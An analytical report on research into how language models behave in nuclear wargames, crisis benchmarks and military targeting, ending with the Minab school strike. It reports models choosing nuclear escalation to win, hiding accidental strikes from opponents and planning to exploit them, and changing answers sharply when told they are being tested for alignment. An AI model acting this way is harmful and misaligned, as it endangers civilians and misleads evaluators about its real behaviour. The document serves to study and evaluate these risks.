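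Even the game figures can mislead about how the models usually behaved. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an online forum, points out that no model chose tactical use or anything above it in more than 11 percent of its moves. The figures also count some threats as tactical use. A threat against cities ranks higher on the ladder than a limited strike, so a player who made the threat without firing anything would still count as having reached tactical use. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a weapon. Nuclear weapons may therefore have gone off in slightly fewer than 20 games, but they clearly went off in most of the games played.

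Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear moves and after 18 percent of tactical nuclear uses, although *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a popular account of the study, gives 25 percent for tactical use as well.

Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo, the norm against any use of nuclear weapons since 1945, did little to restrain the models. They treated all-out war as a separate and much more serious step, but this threshold was far higher than the one people have observed. The tournament covered only crises between two nuclear-armed rivals, whereas *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also tests models on proliferation and arms control.

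Payne also suggests that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because the only crises available for study ended without nuclear use. Panda and Reddie object to drawing conclusions about people from games like these. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement, and consider it a category error to treat a contest between models as a wargame. They accept that we can learn something about models from the results, as does Payne, who calls the subject "machine psychology". Panda and Reddie's objection is sound against the suggestion about the human taboo, since no person played in the tournament, but it is much weaker against the finding about the models. League and Dawson add that wargames should cover any decision-maker, because people and AI may make future decisions together.

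### Deadlines, concessions and the scoring rule

Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. With a deadline, GPT-5.2's typical peak of escalation also changed, from deploying tactical nuclear weapons near the front to threatening strategic attack. On the last turn of the race for mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

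If the effect is real, testing a model only in open-ended crises would miss the behaviour that matters most. The effect would also matter in practice because planners are most likely to turn to a model when time is short, as Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher, said in an interview quoted by Common Dreams.

The games with deadlines also had higher stakes than the open-ended ones. In one scenario, the models were told that a nuclear attack was imminent and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the overthrow of the government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. The open-ended scenarios involved lower stakes, such as the loyalty of allies. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the imminent-attack scenario that had no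 enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline had some effect, but Payne gives no numbers for those rounds. A direct test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

A more serious problem is that the scoring rule rewards the side that escalates further. If one side launches a full conventional offensive, which has a value of 80, and the other moves nuclear weapons forward, at 175, the second side gains territory based on the gap of 95. If the first side had offered a small concession instead, at −5, the gap would have been 180 and its loss nearly twice as large. If both sides return to their starting positions, neither gains anything, so the side that is behind stays on course to lose. The rules do penalize escalation in one way, since nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but they include no penalty for dead civilians or ruined cities.

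The models did not see the numbers, but they could see after each turn who had gained ground. According to the forum critique, the setup tied aggression to winning. That makes it hard to accept one of Payne's broader conclusions, that GPT-5.2's losses in open-ended games support the theory that rivals will exploit a state that shows restraint. Rivals would do so in this game because the rules give territory to whichever side escalates further.

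The same problem affects Payne's "somewhat alarming" finding that no model chose any of the eight concessions. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of moves. Payne suggests that training may have taught them to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they regarded any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a concession lost territory and the instructions repeatedly warned against backing down. In the alliance scenario, for example, appearing weak would cause partners to defect. The result would be more worrying if it held in a game where a timely concession left both sides better off.

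Payne anticipated a related criticism, that the Cold War setting had primed the models to act out Cold War behaviour. He replied in the paper that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting and kept their styles whichever state they played. This is a good answer to the claim that the setting determined their behaviour. It doesn't answer the objection to the scoring, because a rule that pushed every model upwards could still leave large differences between them. Payne does not appear to have replied in print to the later critics.

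### Misjudging the opponent

Planners might want a model to forecast an adversary's next move. In Payne's tournament, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on the ladder, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages are difficult to interpret because the ladder's steps are uneven. The range from a formal protest to all-out conventional war covers 97 points, but the single step from a limited nuclear strike to a nuclear attack on a homeland base covers 125. An average miss of 85 points could therefore be a serious misreading of a conventional crisis or less than one step in a nuclear one.

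The models' forecasts erred in different directions. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. Claude's overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out. Jervis's two kinds of misperception, underestimating an adversary's willingness to fight and overestimating its hostility, both appeared, but in different models. A staff that switched models could therefore change the direction of its forecasting errors, even with the same intelligence.

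Large underestimates were less common, but some came at critical moments. Claude's forecasts fell 200 points or more below the opponent's action 6 percent of the time, Gemini's 8 percent and GPT-5.2's 11 percent. In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. It wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat suggested weakening resolve, and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won.

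Claude had reason to expect restraint from GPT-5.2, which had shown it before. Claude noted that desperation might override this restraint, but did not adjust its forecast enough. Human analysts make the same mistake when they assume an adversary will behave as it did before, even though the situation has changed. The models in the tournament were predicting one another, so the results don't show how well they would forecast a human leader.

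### How a limited strike became all-out war

GPT-5.2 played Gemini in Regime Survival, a game limited to 20 turns. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it threatened the opponent's forces with a nuclear strike but launched only a conventional offensive.

Gemini treated the threat as a bluff. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would choose an all-out conventional mobilisation on turn 19, reasoning that GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. GPT-5.2, behind on territory with almost no time left, signalled and chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as several low-yield strikes on troops, supplies and artillery in the disputed territory, avoiding cities. The accident rule then moved that choice up three steps, to a full attack on the capital and population centres, and the game ended.

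GPT-5.2 escalated deliberately when it decided to use nuclear weapons. Gemini miscalculated when it called the supposed bluff, because it misjudged what its opponent would do. The destruction of the cities corresponds instead to a warfighting error, since the force used went far beyond what the player had ordered. A rule that kept GPT-5.2 away from nuclear options would have prevented the accident, because accidents could happen only at that level, but a better forecast by Gemini would not have.

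This game is weaker evidence about inadvertent escalation than Payne's other games, because it ended before Gemini could respond. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The program notified each affected model of the accident and prompted it to consider informing its opponent, but none did. Some planned to benefit from the accident by appearing reckless. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After an accident by Claude, for instance, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias".

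Payne compares this to the well-known human error of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. The comparison seems a little harsh. Above the lower nuclear levels, Claude's actions exceeded its signals more often than not, so an opponent who took a surprise as intentional would often have been right. The side that had the accident failed more clearly by staying silent, because only it knew that it was an accident. An opponent might not have believed an explanation, but no game tested this.

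The accident rule also distorts the comparison between models. Accidents could only make an action more aggressive, although real failures can work the other way, as when a missile does not fire or an order does not arrive. They were also frequent. With a 10 percent chance on each nuclear-level turn, a player has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident in ten turns:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Two of the three all-out wars came from this rule. One was in the Regime Survival game, and in the other GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning that an accident turned into an attack. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. Payne's paper reports all of this, but it also contrasts Claude's restraint with GPT-5.2's willingness to go to all-out war, and some of its footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose to do so. The forum critique is right to reject that account, because neither GPT-5.2 nor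 Claude ever chose all-out war. Claude may also have been lucky, because the extreme move it used most, the strategic threat, was only two steps below all-out war.

GPT-5.2 does not look cautious even after correcting for accidents. In one of the two games that ended in all-out war, it had already chosen several nuclear strikes, and in the other it had chosen the last step before a strategic attack. Some crossings of the tactical threshold may also have been accidents, since a limited strike is only one step above a nuclear threat, but Payne does not count accidental crossings separately.

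### Why the models escalated

Panda and Reddie blame the models' escalation on their training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, are about threats, commitment and resolve, and there is far less writing on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on others believing them. The private conversations in which officials doubt their own threats are rarely in the training data. A model could therefore overestimate how resolute nuclear leaders are.

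This is plausible, and it fits the models' frequent references to credibility and escalation ladders. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2, which presumably learned from much of the same literature, was so restrained in open-ended games. One way to test it is to change the language of the prompt, since different languages carry different cultural associations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English, and varies the prompt language to examine whether such associations can strengthen restraint.

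A model may also repeat a familiar story instead of reasoning about the situation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Nuclear crises have no comparable history for a model to repeat, but it could draw on the large body of fiction and strategic scenarios about them in the same way.

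Payne's own explanation for GPT-5.2's behaviour is based on a later stage of training, in which developers reward answers that people rate highly. Raters tend to favour diplomatic language, so the model may learn to avoid escalation even when escalating would win the game. A deadline could then overcome that reluctance. Panda and Reddie describe this as a hypothesis about how training makes models escalate, but Payne mainly uses it to explain the model's restraint and why that restraint gave way. Payne admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the explanation without access to the training details.

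Fear may also affect escalation. Kennedy and Khrushchev were afraid of nuclear war in 1962, and Payne suggests that a model reasoning about it in the abstract may lack the restraint that fear provides. In a remark reported by Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations* (2026), Zhao suggests more broadly that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. Both ideas are hard to test. GPT-5.2's efforts to spare cities show that a model can act on some limits whether or not it feels anything.

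The most testable explanation is that the escalation comes from the goals a game sets. League and Dawson had models play two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the designers gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

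League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, which may explain why the results differ from Payne's. They propose a few hundred runs with a single fixed model, changing only who sets the goals and whether the moves come from a menu. This would cost little compared with most military research. The experiment should also include a version that assigns the goal of ending the crisis, to test whether any explicit goal leads to escalation or only the goal of winning.

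Payne cautions that the tournament's 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, that the scenarios cover a small part of what could happen, and that the models would soon be replaced, as they have been. Payne also told Axios that nobody is handing launch authority to a chatbot, and that the concern is with models that advise human strategists.

If the escalation came from assigned goals, that would not be reassuring for that use. A planning staff usually gives a model an objective, and often a deadline, then asks for courses of action, rather than asking what two countries should do about a border. This is closer to the third version of League and Dawson's game than to the first. A commander could reduce the risk by including limits on escalation in the request, as the president did in Lamparth's scenario. But the simulated teams in that scenario were told to avoid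 escalating the crisis, and in the first move they were still more prone to escalate than the experts.

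## Whether models have a stable tendency to escalate

Calling a model escalatory means predicting that it will escalate again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* counts a pattern in a model's answers as a tendency only if it persists through changes that should not matter, such as repeating the question or reordering the options. If a model given the same file recommends a blockade in the morning and negotiations in the afternoon, a commander cannot learn its bias and correct for it.

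Every answer involves some chance. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the likeliest token. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of runs. A single run will usually contain no threat, and the chance that five runs in a row contain none is still about a third:

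0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A single run is hard to interpret even if it contains a threat, because a model that only sometimes makes threats could produce the same result as one that makes them every time.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) was an early study of how much a model's advice varies. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for written advice in a version of Lamparth's Taiwan crisis. They collected 20 answers at a time and scored how much each pair differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. On this scale, replacing words with synonyms scores about 0.08 and changing the meaning of a text about 0.37. All five models gave answers that differed in meaning. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the differences in the OpenAI models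 but did not remove them. Even at a temperature of zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the advice.

The score measures how much two plans differ, not how much more aggressive one is than the other. In one pair of GPT-4 answers with a score of 0.73, the first plan is to open talks through the United Nations and withdraw a damaged destroyer. The second is to ask for a closed session of the Security Council, set up a hotline and spend $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences. The two plans would give a president quite different advice, but neither starts a war. Changes in escalation are easier to measure with a fixed list of options.

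### The same nuclear question, five times

CSIS built the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark with Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. The two organisations wanted to know how models answer questions about nuclear decisions, though Scale AI's announcement of 3 December, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), states that AI should not make such decisions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern a crisis or conflict and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the crisis and conflict scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

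The 9,514 prompts came from putting different countries into the scenarios and adding sentences to them. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, which gave about 380,000 answers.

In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Two of the five options were nuclear, so picking at random would have given 40 percent, well above the rate for any model. Even so, advice that includes nuclear threats this often could help make such threats seem normal.

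The five answers to a crisis prompt were all the same only 43 percent of the time.

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
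| All models | 43% | 24% |

Some of this disagreement is mild, such as a conventional threat in four runs and conventional force in the fifth. The same model gave both "no escalation" and a nuclear option on only 11 percent of prompts. But on about a quarter of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. For DeepSeek, 78 percent of nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave a non-nuclear answer.

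These models have measurable biases, even though nobody can predict a model's next answer. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed significantly in how they answered the crisis questions. An agency choosing between GLM and ERNIE for thousands of queries would have good reason to expect more nuclear threats from GLM, but an officer who asks one question gets a single answer that may not reflect the model's overall tendency.

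Consistency alone is not reassuring. Gemini was the most consistent model and chose "no escalation" most often, in 58 percent of answers, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent.

A model's behavior in crises also does not predict its answers to other nuclear questions, so "hawkish" and "dovish" are poor labels for a whole model. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. When asked whether a state should pursue its own nuclear weapons, every model almost always answered no.

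### North Korea, the United States and other names

Across all eight models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of choices when the decision-maker in the scenario was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States, although the rest of the text was identical. Pakistan had the second-highest share, at 20 percent. Seven models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

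It is debatable whether changing the country should change a model's answers, because states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The benchmark paper therefore does not call the differences bias. The differences also don't separate the West from its rivals, since France's rate was about the same as Russia's and China's was just below the United Kingdom's.

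An earlier benchmark from much of the same team found differences in the other direction. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios, with many combinations of countries. The models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. The most forceful choices in that benchmark were conventional, such as an attack or a blockade. Perhaps models associate the United States with conventional intervention and North Korea with nuclear threats, but this is a guess, because the models and scenarios also changed between the two benchmarks. A staff that wanted to correct for such a difference would have to measure it for its own model and kind of decision.

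The enemy's identity can also matter. In a small experiment published on a personal website, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 led a country that could save 1,000 of its own civilians only by a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Sonnet ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. Military doctrine could hardly justify that difference, because the number of deaths was the same. The gap is too large to be chance, but it comes from one scenario. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the gap, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker one.

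Added pressure had less effect than the choice of country. Some prompts in the nuclear benchmark stated that the situation endangered the state's survival and named a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This wording increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five models. That is some evidence of stability, although two sentences in a multiple-choice question put less pressure on a model than a losing position on the last turn of a game.

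### What multiple choice can establish

A model might pick an option because it comes first, or pick a forceful one because the list lacks the answer it would otherwise give. The benchmark was tested for both problems. In the crisis scenarios, each position on the list received between 17 and 23 percent of answers, close to the 20 percent expected if position made no difference.

They also reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers and 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects, then described what they would do instead. Two experts compared these 40 proposals with the original options. At least one expert matched the proposal to the model's usual answer in 28 cases, but both did so in only 20. Most proposals combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The original options therefore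 reflect the general direction of the advice but omit the conditions, which are often what a planning staff most needs.

A more serious gap is that nobody has put the same questions to people. Without human answers, there is no way to tell whether 8 to 23 percent is high, or whether agreement on 43 percent of prompts is low. Five colonels might agree less often than that. The paper explains that experts can disagree sharply, so a useful comparison would need many of them. Unlike a colonel who changed his mind, a model in this test could not be asked why its answers differed between runs, because each run started with no memory of the others.

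### One sentence about a test

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers considerably. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Each prompt rated five factors as low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 resulting scenarios ten times in each of two versions, for a total of 12,800 judgments. The versions were identical except that one began, "You are tested for alignment with human values."

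With that sentence, average willingness to start the war fell from 20.72 to 7.29 on a scale of 0 to 100. Every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 26.83 to 0.06, so it refused almost every war, whatever the forecasts.

The sentence also changed which facts influenced the answer most. The table shows how far the answer moved when each fact changed from low to high. The shifts are in standard deviations so that the general fall in scores doesn't distort the comparison. A high probability of success and high domestic support moved the answer towards starting the war, and high values of the other three facts moved it away.

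| Fact | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, probability of success was the most influential fact for 17 of the 20 models. With it, that number fell to eight, and civilian victims mattered most for the other 12. Civilian victims moved to the top mainly because probability of success lost influence. Their own effect barely rose, and the rise could be chance, so the new ranking is weak evidence of greater concern for civilians. Soldiers' deaths and economic costs also lost influence, so the models did not become more sensitive to human costs in general.

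Models may behave better when they know someone is watching, but the sentence also gives a strong hint about what the tester wants, and a model that followed the hint would change its answers in the same way. Chupilkin acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values", and does not accuse any model of deception. A third version that asked models to consider human values without mentioning a test would help distinguish these explanations.

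Whatever the explanation, if testers of a military system tell the model that they are checking its values, they may approve it on the basis of answers that officers will never see in use. They should run the same tasks with and without that statement, in the wording that staff use. That may not be enough, because earlier research found that models can sometimes recognise a test from its content.

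Testers should also vary the facts, because a model can give an acceptable answer for a poor reason. For example, they could submit the same strike plan with 2 expected civilian deaths and with 200, and see whether the recommendation changes. A model that rejects both plans may look safe, but its answer may not depend on the number of deaths.

Rare failures require many runs. If a model gives a dangerous recommendation once in 100 answers, five runs have a 95 percent chance of missing it. It takes about 300 runs to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

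0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The work has to start again whenever the model changes.

### Reasoning in Japanese

The language a model reasons in can affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Rian Touchent gave nine models the last move of a game between two invented countries. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons. A launch would win the game immediately, and the other side could not retaliate. The prompt told the model that its country's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics.

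Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was far ahead and had no need to launch. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs. When its side was losing badly, the language made little difference. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

Touchent then told Claude which language to reason in, again with Claude's side far ahead. The table shows the share of runs in which Claude launched.

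| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. The drop from 93 to 37 percent occurred with the same English scenario, so translation can't explain it. This answers one objection to the main experiment, that another Claude model had translated the prompts and might have softened them.

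An English prompt with no instruction about language led to launches in 40 percent of runs. Telling the model to write all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 percent. This is surprising because the model would presumably have written in English anyway, so the instruction should not have mattered.

Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons carries associations with victims and moral duty. Claude did use moral language more often in Japanese, in 80 percent of runs compared with 43 percent in English. In the English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. These figures don't show whether the moral language influenced the decision or only accompanied it.

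Prompting in languages other than English does not reliably make models more cautious. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language. When far ahead, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of the English runs, 13 percent of the Japanese runs, and all of the French and Portuguese runs. Allies that query the same model in different languages could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis.

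### Evidence of restraint

Not every study finds models more warlike than people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four training simulations, on the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. The students represented governments or organisations and chose economic, security and political actions from menus written by their instructors. The models received the same briefings and menus.

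In the first round, Gemini and Claude chose the same action as the students slightly more than half the time, and Grok did so a quarter of the time. The models' explanations mostly concerned stability, cooperation and avoiding escalation. Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models are broadly risk-averse and may even be poor at representing an adversary who thinks in terms of power.

In the second round, the models' agreement with the students fell to between 16 and 33 percent. This was about what random picking would have produced, since each menu had three to six options and a random choice would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. The models also chose more severe actions than in the first round, and to some extent the students did too.

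The procedure may explain part of that fall. The students discussed the results of the first round before making their second set of choices. Under the published prompt, a model gives its choices for both rounds in one answer, so the models apparently chose their second moves without learning the results of the first. Each model also decided for every government, so it had no independent opponent to misjudge.

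A model's cooperative explanations are weaker evidence of restraint than its actions. The category that Solopova and colleagues found most often, "Strategic Stability & De-escalation", also covers deterrence and the balance of power, so a model could use it to justify a naval deployment. Staff who read only the explanation might think a plan is milder than it is.

The case for optimism is that simple instructions can reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* used one small model, Mistral-7B, to rerun a version of Rivera's simulation, in which eight invented nations interact for 14 days. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before each move reduced the average score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Asking it to balance its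 objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary reduced the score by 28 percent, and giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 percent.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero, with the instructions unchanged, cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. The scoring helps explain the drop. A single nuclear attack outweighs dozens of peaceful actions, so a few unlikely choices can raise the average a great deal, and a low temperature makes unlikely choices rarer. Some of the escalation at temperature 1 was therefore probably due to chance in the sampling. If a model's most likely choice was to escalate, lowering the temperature would make it escalate more reliably.

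The paper argues that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model, one peaceful starting scenario and ten simulations per setting. The simulation also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that always gives way would score very well. A sentence about de-escalation is still easy to add, although a similar instruction was not enough in Lamparth's experiment. If such a sentence can halve a model's escalation score, a careless or aggressive one may well raise it.

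### Why the studies disagree

Several of these studies tested GPT-5.2, so their designs can be compared with roughly the same model in each. It chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers to the benchmark's crisis questions. In Payne's tournament, it reached tactical nuclear use in 9 of the 14 player slots it filled. In the game with the defenceless opponent, it launched in at least 93 percent of runs. The settings differed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain so wide a range.

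The most important difference is probably what the task rewards. The benchmark and the student simulations have no winner, while Payne's and Touchent's games reward escalation, so a model that launches in Touchent's has done what the rules favour. That behaviour is worrying in a system that will receive orders to win, but it doesn't show that the model would recommend a launch if asked for advice on a crisis.

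Length matters too. The benchmark counts single answers, whereas the most alarming figures count whole games in which either side used nuclear weapons at least once. Payne's games lasted about 31 moves on average, counting both players. Even if each move had only a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, almost half of such games would include one:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

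In a crisis, one strike makes another more likely, so a model that rarely chooses nuclear use on single questions can still use nuclear weapons often in long games.

Changing the rules while keeping the models the same gives more direct evidence. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four models play 320 games. In each round, a player could attack or do nothing. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing, and any attack ended the game. With two players and no known final round, 65 percent of games ended in war. That share rose to 81 percent with three players, and fell to 43 percent when two players could send each other public messages.

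When the players knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, as game theory predicts. In the last round the players have no future cooperation to protect, so both should attack. Since each can foresee that, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It may also partly explain why GPT-5.2 was more aggressive under a deadline in Payne's games.

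The four models differed widely in how often they went to war under the basic rules, but changing the rules had similar effects on all of them. Their response to incentives therefore varied less between models than their general level of aggression. A test for military use should include the objective, the deadline and the channels of communication that the staff would have in a real crisis. It should also compare a version that rewards only winning with one that counts the harm war causes, since no study has yet made this comparison with the same model and the same crisis.

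## How a wrong target gets struck: the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. By nearly every account, the strike was a warfighting error, because American planners believed they were hitting a military target. Critics blamed AI within days, but the public still does not know exactly what it contributed.

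### Five sources of error

Errors at several points can lead to a strike on the wrong target. The table illustrates these errors with the hypothetical warehouse by the port, where a command suspects anti-ship missiles are stored.

| Origin | What goes wrong | What a language model could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong data | The missiles left last month, but the database entry still lists them | Repeat the old entry as current, or notice a newer report that contradicts it |
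| Wrong inference | Analysts see furniture lorries and conclude that they carry missiles | Draw the same conclusion in a strike file, or suggest the innocent explanation |
| Wrong transmission | One analyst knows the missiles have gone, but the planners never hear of it | Leave the fact out of a summary, or find it in a search |
| Failed check | A reviewer approves the file without looking at recent images | Write a file so polished that nobody doubts it, or list what still needs verifying |
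| Wrong execution | The missile hits the building next door | Very little, unless an agent passes coordinates to a weapon |

A failed check does harm only if something else has already gone wrong, so a single strike often involves more than one of these errors. A language model can also turn one kind of error into another. If a model invents a sentence in a summary and an analyst saves that summary to the warehouse file, the sentence becomes wrong data for the next person who opens the file.

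All five kinds of error are older than AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and killed 290 people. Later investigations attributed this to human error by overwhelmed personnel (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

### From naval base to school

The US government has confirmed very little about Minab on the record. These are the main steps and how firmly each is established.

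| Step | Status |
| --- | --- |
| By 2016, walls separate the school from a naval base | Visible in satellite images |
| In 2019, an analyst notes the change in a tool with no link to the target database | Reported from unnamed officials |
| The database continues to list the site as military | Reported from unnamed officials |
| Commanders bypass warnings that their intelligence is old | Reported from unnamed officials |
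| The Maven Smart System recommends the site for the first day | Reported from unnamed officials; other sources dispute how much the software mattered |
| A person approves the target | Officially confirmed as general practice, but not who approved this target |
| A US missile hits the school | Partly confirmed by the head of Central Command; disputed by President Trump |
| An investigating officer submits a report in April | Stated by members of Congress; the Pentagon has not published it |

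The school building once stood inside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy. Satellite images analysed for the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) show a wall around the school by 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. The base was still less than 100 yards away, and the school may have kept some link to it, but such a link would not make the school a lawful target.

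American planners work from a database that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains. Each site in it has a number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry current. For Minab, that was probably the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, a person familiar with targeting told the Post. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

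These details of the database and the analyst's note come from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report that appears to be Bloomberg's work. In 2019 the analyst recorded in a separate digital tool that the site had changed. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but the main entry stayed wrong because nobody carried the analyst's correction over to it.

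The same article cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the imagery dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, so its age alone cannot explain the mistake. Either nobody looked at it closely, or someone did and the entry stayed the same.

The software that the Pentagon uses to develop targets also had general alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). That account draws on CNN, whose reporting Cohen continues in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

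### What Maven contributed

In March, people familiar with the planning told the Post that Maven had suggested targets in Iran, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance, though they were describing the campaign in general. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the military's internal review. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the Minab site for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had too much confidence in its recommendations.

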